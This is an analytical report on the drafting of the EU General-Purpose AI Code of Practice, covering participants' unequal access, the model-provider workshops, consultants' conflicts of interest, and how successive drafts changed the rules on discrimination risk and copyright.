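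The AI Act lets independent experts support the process and advise the AI Office, but does not provide for them to write the text. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that the drafting process conflicted with the procedural requirements of European law. There is, however, a practical case for having experts write the text. With hundreds of participants who disagreed about almost everything and a deadline in May, a text that needed general agreement would probably have had very little substance or been very late.

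The AI Office had considerable influence too. It wrote the consultation questions, selected the chairs, set the timetable and gave the chairs legal advice. Together with the AI Board, it would later judge whether the chairs' work was adequate. Its officials also added their own box to the second draft, suggesting that some of the material on systemic risk might belong in AI Office guidelines instead.

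How the chairs and the officials settled their differences is not public. The chairs signed a declaration that bars them until July 2030 from disclosing details of the drafting without the AI Office's written approval. Until then, outsiders can compare requests with changes in the text but will seldom learn why the chairs accepted or refused a request.

### The later drafts and the final text

The AI Office repeated the procedure for the next two drafts, with different amounts of time.

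| Text | Published | Working group meetings | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 18–21 November | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 13–17 January | 15 January 2025 | 27 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | None | None |

The second period was the longest, but it included Christmas and New Year. The AI Office had also scheduled the meetings on company governance and copyright for 16 and 17 January, after written comments were due, so participants had to write to the chairs before hearing them explain the new draft.

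The chairs had planned to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February but took about three weeks longer. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, they wanted to take account of the feedback and make the text legally robust, at a time when some industry executives were criticising the draft rules. The third draft was easier to read and came as four documents, with 2 commitments for all model providers and 16 for those whose models carry systemic risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also directed readers to a website that explained parts of the text.

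The third draft was the last version on which the whole plenary could comment. Model providers had another workshop in the week of 24 March, and the plenary met on 28 March to hear a summary of the discussions. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and downstream companies, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

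The final text came more than three months after the comment period ended, a longer gap than between any earlier versions. Some exchanges continued in that time. In June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported talks with leading AI companies to secure their support, although the companies had still not seen the crucial parts on copyright.

On 10 July 2025, after the legal deadline of 2 May, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* announced that the Commission had "received" the Code from the 13 experts. This wording presents the experts as the authors and the Commission as the recipient, which plays down how closely its officials had worked on the text. Three weeks later, the AI Office and the AI Board declared the Code adequate.

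### The training-data template and the guidelines

The Commission prepared two related documents outside the drafting of the Code. Both affect what model providers must do, and the chairs wrote neither.

The first is a template for the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires from every model provider. Article 56 lists the level of detail in this summary among the subjects for a code of practice. The AI Office nevertheless wrote the template itself, so even providers that decline to sign the Code have to fill it in.

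Outsiders could comment on the template twice, though never on a full draft. The 2024 consultation included questions about it. The AI Office then presented a preliminary structure to the plenary and accepted written comments until 31 January 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. The AI Office promised to report on this feedback during the March working group meetings, and planned to discuss the template with national governments and Parliament before the Commission adopted it. Although the template is compulsory and the code is voluntary, plenary participants had one round of written comments on the template's preliminary outline and three on drafts of the code.

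The other document is the Commission's guidelines on who has to follow the rules. They explain when a model counts as general-purpose, when it carries systemic risk, and who its provider is. A company that retrains an existing model on its own data may become a provider itself.

The European Commission consulted the public on these questions in April and May 2025, after comments on the third draft of the Code had closed on 30 March. It published the guidelines on 18 July, eight days after the Code. A small company that adapts other companies' models therefore had to decide whether to spend time on the three drafts when it had only the AI Office's provisional answers about whether the rules would apply to it.

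## Did all participants in the Code have equal access?

Campaigners and companies both complained that they were outnumbered in the drafting of the Code. Each side could cite supporting figures, because published estimates of industry's share of the plenary range from about 20% to nearly half.

### Who was in the plenary

The European Commission has published several totals for participation. In March 2025 it used both "nearly 1000" and "more than 1000" on the same web page, and in July it announced that the final Code reflected input from over 1,000 stakeholders. Its highest figure, over 1,400, is close to the combined number of plenary participants and replies to the 2024 consultation, so it may count twice anyone who took part in both.

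The European Commission let participants join more than one of the four working groups. Each group had about 300 members, so the combined total of about 1,200 may count some participants more than once.

Many participants represented an organisation, while others were academics or experts who joined in their own name. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl on 30 April 2025, puts the number of organisations at nearly 400. The Commission's announcements list the kinds of participant but not their shares, so the percentages people cite come from other sources.

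Laura Caroli's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (CSIS, early 2025) puts industry at roughly 20% of participants. *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), a paper from the non-profit European Partnership for Democracy, puts industry at nearly half and civil society at 11%. *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a Disruptive Competition Project blog post from the technology trade association CCIA, counts only the companies that develop general-purpose models and puts them at 4%. The table shows how many participants or organisations each percentage would represent.

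| Group | Reported share | Out of 1,000 participants | Out of 400 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (CSIS) | About 20% | 200 | 80 |
| Industry (European Partnership for Democracy) | Nearly half | Nearly 500 | Nearly 200 |
| Civil society (European Partnership for Democracy) | 11% | 110 | 44 |
| Model developers (Disruptive Competition Project) | 4% | 40 | 16 |

The two figures for industry are consistent if Caroli counted people, the European Partnership for Democracy counted organisations, and most companies sent one person. Industry would then have had about 200 people in the plenary, and most of the other participants would have been individual academics and experts. This is only a likely explanation, since neither text describes how the percentages were calculated.

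The categories also differ. Caroli counts rightsholders' organisations as civil society, along with consumer groups, human rights groups and organisations concerned about existential risks from AI. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* (2024) lists rightsholders, academia and civil society separately. If the European Partnership for Democracy used categories similar to the Office's, its 11% figure excludes authors' and publishers' associations. Some of them may be in the "other" category, which the Partnership criticises as ambiguous.

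"Industry" is just as broad, covering Google and OpenAI but also small firms that build products on their models and depend on those companies for technical information. A small firm may well want stricter duties for model providers, as the European Digital SME Alliance did in 2022. Google could therefore be in a small minority in the plenary even if businesses made up nearly half of the organisations.

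### What happened in the meetings

The investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl is the most detailed account of how the meetings worked. It draws on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some anonymous. The participants it names come from civil society organisations, a think tank and the European Writers' Council, an association of authors' organisations. None is a chair, an AI Office official or an employee of a model provider. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that two of its representatives spoke to the investigators, and also says that the process favoured the AI industry.

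This selection of interviewees makes the report a weak guide to the AI Office's motives. It is a better source for the meeting rules, because hundreds of people attended and could have contradicted it. MediaLaws gives a similar account of how working group members could contribute.

Only ten preselected participants could speak at each meeting. Everyone else could submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool, and vote for other people's questions. The AI Office normally considered the ten questions with the most votes, although the investigators' sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said they could only react to speakers with emojis.

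With about 300 members in a group, one in thirty could speak at any one meeting. Some limit was unavoidable, and letting all 300 speak freely on a video call would hardly have been more democratic. Ranking the questions by votes also saved time, but it favoured those that interested many people. A question about how long an outside tester needs access to a model will attract fewer votes than a general one about whether testing should be compulsory, even if the first is more useful to the chairs.

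Voting also gives an advantage to participants who coordinate, but some participants struggled to find allies. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to see who might agree with her. A company that belongs to a trade association has less need to do this, because the association already brings like-minded firms together.

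All participants could also comment in writing, which was probably the most useful channel for those without a speaking slot. Both sides complained about the deadlines. The Disruptive Competition Project objected that stakeholders had only ten days to comment on the first draft. The official period was 14 days, ten of them working days. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had received the document under discussion. The third draft was delayed and then arrived without notice. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, about a "rushed procedure".

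The same deadline was harder for some participants than for others. Civil society organisations often had one or two people to follow the whole process. An anonymous source at a non-profit claimed that the large technology companies had more people in their policy teams than all civil society organisations combined. Nobody can check that claim as it stands, but a company with several lobbyists and lawyers could divide the work in a way that a small charity could not. MediaLaws adds that the schedule disadvantaged people who could not spend a full working day on it, such as single mothers and some disabled people.

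Written participation fell over time. The general feedback form drew 229 responses on the second draft and 158 on the third. Responses to the form for the working group on identifying and assessing systemic risks fell from 150 to 107. Fatigue is a likely cause, since the third draft was hardly less controversial than the second. The totals do not show whether charities stopped responding sooner than companies.

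### The provider workshops

Model providers belonged to the plenary and could use all the channels open to other participants, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI.

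The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) describes the plan for the meeting on 23 October 2024. A joint opening would be followed by one session on systemic risks and another on transparency and copyright. The chairs would lead the discussion with questions, some based on providers' written answers to the consultation. Providers could therefore explain or correct their submissions in person, while a charity that had answered the same consultation had to rely on its written submission.

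The timing of this workshop gave providers a considerable advantage. The European Commission confirms that the first draft was based on the consultation and the provider workshop. The working groups did not discuss the text until the following month, after the chairs had chosen a structure and proposed the main measures. Participants can still change a draft at that stage, but they have to persuade its drafters to revise text they have just published.

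By the end of March 2025, the chairs had held or scheduled four rounds of provider workshops. The table compares providers' access with that of everyone else.

| Stage | Model providers | Other plenary participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Consultation and a workshop with the chairs | Consultation |
| Working group meetings | Access under the general rules | Access under the general rules |
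| Written comments on three drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Separate workshops, November 2024 to March 2025 | Three further rounds | One for civil society, after the third draft |
| April to July 2025 | Consultations, and reportedly bilateral meetings and sight of the text | No further round of comments |

The AI Office promised to offset the closed workshops by sending high-level minutes to all plenary participants, and the European Commission repeated the promise in December 2024. But sources told the investigators, whose report appeared four months later, that participants had not received any. The Commission's files contain minutes of five workshops. If the sources are right, the AI Office failed to distribute documents it could easily have sent.

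The minutes would have been of limited help because the workshops followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. A consumer group could have learned from the minutes that providers considered a measure unworkable, but not whether one company or all of them had objected. It could still have answered the argument in its next written comments. Without the minutes, it had to guess what providers had told the chairs.

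Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, rejected the investigation's findings. Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes him as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own web page, where it said that providers were invited to dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". Regnier denied this difference in access, although the Commission defended it on that page by calling providers the main addressees of the Code.

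Access outside these meetings is harder to compare. The chairs could meet any participant who asked, but their confidentiality declaration makes it difficult to find out whom they met. Some participants also approached people other than the chairs. Google complained about the process in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, and both Google and Microsoft sent lobby papers to national governments, whose representatives on the AI Board would later assess the Code. Authors and civil society organisations wrote to Virkkunen, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament told her they were concerned about the third draft.

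### The civil society workshop and the last three months

Civil society organisations did have a dedicated workshop, although MediaLaws writes that neither they nor academics were ever invited to one. The chairs announced plans for the civil society workshop with the third draft, and the investigators report that it took place. The mistake may reflect how little the workshop changed.

Civil society organisations had long asked for a workshop of their own. Van der Geest said that when they got one, they learned that only minor changes were still possible. Her account comes from one side, but the schedule supports it. Providers had met the chairs before the first draft, when nearly everything was open, while civil society met them after the third, when the chairs had one version left to write and the May deadline was weeks away.

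The chairs said in their letter with the third draft that they were striving to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But experts in the working groups complained of a distinct lack of transparency in the final months, according to Torchio and Goodger (2025) in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a study for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The experts had no such complaint about the early months. They dated the change to around the publication of the third draft and blamed the Commission, not the chairs.

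The most serious allegation about this period appears in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an opinion article of 30 June 2025. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had retired that year from a senior post at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. Both were well placed to hear about such meetings, but their article cites no source and does not name the companies.

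Other evidence supports part of this claim. MediaLaws also mentions consultations with providers between the third draft and the final Code, and the press reported talks with leading AI companies in June. The Commission therefore very likely negotiated with some providers after the comment period for everyone else had closed. It is less certain that they saw a complete draft, because the copyright parts were reportedly still missing during the June talks.

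Late access of this kind matters more than an extra workshop in the autumn. A provider that reads an almost finished text can name the few sentences that would stop it from signing, and the drafters know that no other participant will get to reply. Earlier in the process, a rights organisation could see each concession in the next draft and object to it, but after March the next text the plenary saw was the final one.

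### The case for treating providers differently

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed" by other stakeholders. They were outnumbered, but the plenary did not vote on the drafts, so a majority could not impose anything on Google. The numbers did matter in the ranking of questions and in the polls. They also meant that the chairs had many submissions from other participants to read alongside those of the providers, but the providers had the workshops to make up for this.

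Trade associations had argued for a special role for providers before the drafting began. *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), written by two lawyers and published by CCIA, recommends that the AI Office "clearly differentiate" providers' input from that of others. It argues that knowledge of the technology is concentrated in the few companies that develop general-purpose models. It adds that, because signing is voluntary, providers that dislike the process or the result can rely on their own compliance measures instead.

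Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess cite the EU's data protection law as evidence that codes can fail for lack of interest. Six years after the law took effect, regulators had approved only two transnational codes of conduct and six national ones. Some legal scholars attribute the low number to the cost and burden of getting a code adopted. The comparison is limited because a company loses little by ignoring a data protection code, whereas a provider that refuses to sign the AI Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

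Caroli similarly warned that if the process happened "against" industry, the Code would have no legitimacy and serve no purpose. She thought the drafters should have sought consensus, as standards bodies do, with industry taking joint responsibility for the outcome. She also asked providers to engage constructively and accept responsibility for their power.

Nemitz and Oueslati answer that some people in the EU had judged the Code's success by whether companies signed it, which let providers weaken the text by threatening not to sign. They argue that the AI Act binds these companies anyway, and that the Commission could adopt the Code for the whole EU without their consent. The Commission did have that power at the time, but using it against the opposition of the leading developers and the US government would have taken more political will than it was showing that spring.

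Even a civil society representative critical of the providers told the investigators, anonymously, that the Code would be "a joke" without the providers' signatures. This person thought the drafters wanted to give providers only enough to make them sign. Civil society organisations could make no threat comparable to refusing to sign. They could leave, as Reporters Without Borders did, but others stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them.

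Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise. The Commission had included civil society, which the AI Act did not require, and had given providers direct access to the chairs. This is a reasonable defence of holding provider workshops at all. The chairs needed to know how companies test their models, and engineers may speak more freely about weaknesses without competitors' customers and several hundred strangers present.

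The providers' expertise is a poor defence of some other choices, since it did not require the AI Office to withhold minutes or to wait until after the third draft to offer civil society a workshop. Expertise is also a weaker reason for giving providers more access on copyright than on safety testing. Authors and publishers know at least as much as AI companies about licensing and about how they reserve their rights, and they had the same interest in explaining this to the chairs before the first draft.

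Outside assessments of the process differ. Torchio and Goodger conclude that the Commission managed most of it skilfully and inclusively, despite the loss of transparency near the end. They note that no EU law regulates how codes of practice are developed, and recommend official procedures with fairer representation for future codes. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, are much more critical. They describe the Code as co-produced with industry and warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They compare the Code's wording with that of the AI Act and the expert group's 2019 guidelines. This can show how the texts divide responsibility between companies and public authorities, but not who persuaded the chairs to write the Code that way.

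### The consultants

MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* reported that external consultants would manage the drafting process for the AI Office. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The Commission awarded it under a 2022 framework agreement and so did not have to start an entirely new tender.

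Insiders told the investigators that the consultants handled communications, dealt with participants, collected questions for the meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. The last task is the most sensitive because the chairs had little time to read hundreds of submissions, and a summary affects which arguments a busy reader notices. There is no evidence that the consultants distorted any comments. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

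All three had ties to model providers, though of different kinds:

- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. In late 2024, while it was already supporting the AI Office, it received a Microsoft partner award. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
- **Intellera** had belonged to the consultancy Accenture since April 2024. Accenture calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
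- **CEPS** counted Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Membership cost between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and gave companies access to its policy task forces and a say in its research priorities.

According to earlier reporting, Wavestone had no model providers among its clients. This may be literally true, because a firm that helps other companies install Copilot can be paid by those companies rather than by Microsoft. It would still have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft. The fees CEPS received are small compared with a large think tank's budget, but five of the companies with most at stake in the Code were paying them.

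EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. The Commission had also asked bidders to declare any conflict of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa in Finland, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion and that business ties do not automatically amount to a conflict. He considered the arrangement potentially problematic from a democratic point of view, but not illegal. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

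Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the Commission had not answered the two groups' follow-up questions by early June, when they took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In their complaint of 4 June, the groups argued that the Commission should have rejected the contractors. Kroet reported that the complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera, which the groups believed had a direct commercial interest in rules for general-purpose AI.

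The groups could point to earlier cases. In 2020 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for hiring the asset manager BlackRock to study how banking supervision could take account of environmental and social factors. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case* reports her conclusion that the Commission had not checked carefully enough for conflicts of interest. In 2023 the Ombudsman examined a contract the Commission had given to a consultancy specialised in competition law for a study on EU merger policy. The Commission ended that contract during the inquiry because people might have seen the result as biased.

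The consultants for the Code had a different role, since they supported a drafting process and did not write a study of their own. The complaint also came only five weeks before the chairs published the Code, so even a quick decision could hardly have changed who summarised the comments.

Neither the Ombudsman nor the two groups appear to have announced an outcome. A later case, which is easy to confuse with this one, does not concern the consultants. On 19 February 2026, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The inquiry concerned whether the Code exempts providers from keeping information about energy consumption that the AI Act requires. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on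 guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records that she asked the Commission for more clarity on this point.

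## Whose requests do the changes between drafts match?

Model providers had more access to the chairs than anyone else, but the successive drafts are better evidence of whether they changed the Code.

### Four versions side by side

Participants disputed all five provisions in the table. The "robots.txt" in the second row is a file listing the pages that a website's owner asks crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) not to visit.

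| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | One of five mandatory risks | Moved to risks "for potential consideration" | Not one of four mandatory risks, but an example that providers "will draw upon" when looking for others |
| Training data from third parties | "Due diligence" before signing a contract | "Due diligence", with "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain and check assurances | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No check |
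| Lawful access to copyrighted works | Providers must ensure it | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | Crawlers must "not circumvent" paywalls | Same rule for crawlers |
| Pirate sites | No crawling | "Reasonable and proportionate measures" to exclude "widely known" sites | "Reasonable efforts" to exclude sites that courts or authorities have recognised as pirate sites | Providers must exclude such sites |
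| Key performance indicators | Mostly missing | Preliminary examples | None | None |

Law firms' notes confirm two of the entries for the first draft. A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* and DLA Piper (2024) both list large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks and mention a rule against crawling pirate sites. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the step providers had to take before contracting for datasets.

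Most of the weakening happened between the second and third drafts. The last round of changes was less one-sided. It tightened the rule on pirate sites but removed the check on third-party data.

A weaker text is not always a concession to industry, as the key performance indicators show. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) contained dozens of them. A company could have met the 100% target for one indicator without any countermeasures, because it measured the share of risk levels for which the company had provided either a description of countermeasures "or a statement that such mitigations do not yet exist".

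In the third draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, the chairs said they had removed some indicators because they were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving its purpose. They said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead, and told participants not to expect any indicators in the final Code.

That reason is convincing for percentages but less so for some of the copyright indicators, which only required companies to keep records. One covered every copyright assurance a company had obtained from a data seller, and another covered the list of pirate sites it had excluded. The chairs moved a few of the indicators' requirements into the rules themselves, such as having the copyright policy in a single document, but did not move these two.

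### Why the list of risks mattered

Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so their obligations depend on which risks count as systemic. In the second draft, the chairs divided these risks into two tiers. Every provider had to treat five as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Providers also had to define in advance what level of each risk they identified would be unacceptable.

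The lower tier included privacy violations, child sexual abuse material, and damage to democracy or the environment. Providers only had to consider these when they looked for additional systemic risks.

Suppose a model gives lower ratings to job applications from people with foreign-sounding names. The harm is limited if one employer uses it, but if hundreds of recruitment products run on the same model, they may all share its bias, and applicants whom one company rejects unfairly will face the same bias at the next. The second draft gave this spread of bias across many products as an example of the risk. It excluded deliberate misuse of a model and the lawful exercise of free expression.

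The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, had wanted a broader definition. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) asked the chairs to delete "large-scale" and "illegal". It feared that "large-scale" would lead providers to neglect discrimination against small minorities. It also argued that "illegal" was too narrow, because it was not yet clear exactly how anti-discrimination law applies to such models.

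The chairs did neither. According to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft used "large-scale discrimination" as the heading and put "illegal" in the description. The second draft kept "large-scale" in the heading and added "illegal" to it.

### The request from Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask national governments to support moving "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional tier. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained the confidential papers in which the companies made this request.

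Two companies are very unlikely to write the same passage independently. They probably shared a draft or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. The papers are therefore good evidence that the companies coordinated, but they do not show that the chairs read the request, because the companies addressed it to governments.

It could easily have reached the chairs, because the European Commission had planned a workshop with model providers for the week of 20 January 2025 and another with the governments' representatives for the week after.

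Meta's paper was more general, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Meta had also said publicly that the Code went beyond the scope of the AI Act, and Google and Microsoft repeated that argument in their papers. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

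### The third draft and the protests

In the third draft, of 11 March 2025, the chairs made the change Google and Microsoft wanted by moving discrimination to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". A provider had to select a risk from this list only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

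In the recruitment example, a provider could now argue that older and weaker models also treat applicants unfairly. The risk would then not be specific to advanced capabilities, so the provider would not have to test for it.

Critics described the list as optional, and Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* called it "shockingly broad". "Optional" goes slightly too far, because providers had to assess any risk that met both conditions and document their selection of risks in a report to the AI Office, which could then ask about omissions. But the provider would make the first judgement. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 told the investigators that companies would decide for themselves what was foreseeable.

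After the move, the chairs required providers to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the mandatory risks, citing feedback that such levels might not suit the others. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that this removed the most valuable safeguard against discrimination. It welcomed stronger rules on outside assessment, but pointed out that assessors only had to examine the risks the provider had selected.

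Some criticisms of the third draft were inaccurate. Several critics complained that measures against privacy violations and child sexual abuse material had become voluntary, but the chairs had already put both in the lower tier in December. CDT wrote that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether, but they are on its list of other risks. The third draft added a concession on discrimination and stricter conditions for everything in the lower tier.

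Eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including negotiators of the AI Act, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen that March to express "great concern" about the loophole. Their letter is useful evidence of what Parliament's side believed it had agreed to, but it cannot settle what the Act means. The Council had agreed to the same text and may have understood it differently, and judges would give more weight to the wording than to one side's memory of the talks.

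### Fundamental rights in the final text

The chairs did not put discrimination back on the mandatory list. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The manipulation category covers a small part of the discrimination problem, because it includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics such as ethnicity or disability.

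For all other risks, the final text sets out a process:

1. The provider compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It must base the list on five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights.
2. It draws on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material.
3. It analyses the nature and sources of the listed risks. Possible sources include discriminatory bias and, as an addition to the third draft, capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".
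4. It identifies which of the listed risks are systemic, and must then analyse each of those in depth.

ALLAI (2025) likewise reads the process as covering fundamental rights. The process is an improvement on the third draft because a provider has to list potential risks before it can dismiss them. Under the third draft, a provider had to look further only if it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose another systemic risk.

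The third step is weak because being specific to high-impact capabilities is still an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. The provider in the recruitment example can still use the same argument, but only after considering the risk. Civil society organisations and the members of Parliament therefore recovered part of what they had lost, while Google and Microsoft kept the main change they had asked for.

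### Other explanations for the change

The chairs may have had good reasons of their own, most obviously the law. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on such risks. A simple program can discriminate against job applicants, whereas helping an amateur build a biological weapon probably takes a very capable model, so the chairs may have been correcting a mistake in the earlier list.

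CDT disputed that reading. The same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of the risks lawmakers had in mind. The Act also treats a model's reach as a source of systemic risk. A fault in a model that thousands of products use can do far more damage than the same fault in a single program, even if neither is especially capable.

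CDT also cited research that found larger language models showed more prejudice against speakers of African American English, even though they processed the dialect better. If that result holds more generally, some discrimination grows with capability.

CDT has the better argument about the Act's purpose, and the chairs have the better one about the word "specific", because a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. However, the definition was the same in December 2024, when the same chairs required providers to assess the risk of discrimination. Their listed considerations for that choice included whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The law alone therefore cannot explain why they changed their minds within three months.

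One possible explanation is that the drafters wrote the second draft in a hurry. They warned readers that they had not discussed every measure carefully. The AI Office also noted in that draft that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the Code. March may have been the drafters' first chance to apply the definition strictly. Feedback from companies could still have alerted them to the problem, since the companies' main complaint was that the Code went beyond the Act.

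The chairs gave a second reason. They called the risks they had left out "serious" but considered them better addressed by other laws or other parts of the AI Act. CDT went through the laws they named:

- **The rest of the AI Act** mostly covers AI systems, not the models inside them. A company that builds a recruitment tool must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its tool or by giving users technical information. It may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying model.
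- **The General Data Protection Regulation** protects personal data, but how it applies to AI models was still under discussion.
- **The Digital Services Act** requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act** covers a few dominant companies and contains no duty to assess fundamental rights.

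This is a strong reply, and the gap is wider now that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The chairs also applied their reason inconsistently. They kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, although the AI Act already prohibits some manipulative AI and the third draft referred to the Commission's guidelines on those prohibitions.

A third explanation is that the chairs wanted rules that companies could adopt easily. A joint letter from civil society organisations, published by CDT (2025), quotes an argument that the shorter list would make compliance "as easy as possible" because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The organisations replied that those frameworks were inadequate for complying with the Act. If this explanation is right, industry influenced the list without having to lobby for it, because the chairs started from what companies were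 already doing.

Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, had made a related complaint about the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024). It thought the list focused on remote and speculative risks and followed some large developers' definitions.

Political pressure was also growing. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google criticised the draft, Virkkunen promised at a summit in Paris that the Code would not create "any extra burden". At the same summit, US vice president JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. This pressure may have made the chairs and the AI Office more receptive to requests for a shorter list, but it does not explain why they removed discrimination in particular from it.

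### Copyright: from "due diligence" to "reasonable efforts"

On copyright, the model providers faced another organised industry. Publishers, authors and film companies wanted AI companies to show that they had a right to use their training material. Business Europe, an employers' federation, told the Swedish ministry responsible for AI that copyright was the "make or break" chapter of the Code. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that the technology industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

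EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works. Rightsholders can opt out, except when the mining is for scientific research. The dispute was mostly about how much a company must do to check that it has followed these rules, and who has to prove it.

#### Data from third parties

The second draft required a company acquiring a dataset to carry out "copyright due diligence". The company had to make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the seller about the content's copyright status and lawful access to it, and then consider whether those assurances were plausible. If they were insufficient, it had to examine random samples.

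Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would require them to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would "reverse the burden of proof". Normally, a rightsholder who sues has to prove that the company used the work, which is difficult when only the company knows what is in its data. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council complained that companies had used authors' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it".

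In the third draft, the chairs replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The second draft already used "reasonable efforts" in the measure's title and applied the phrase to most of its steps, so Corporate Europe Observatory is only partly right to present the change as a move from a firm duty to a soft one.

The subject of the check changed more. Under the third draft, a company no longer had to ask about copyright status or lawful access. It only had to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data had followed robots.txt, and looking at the seller's website could be enough. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* also describes the new measure as more limited.

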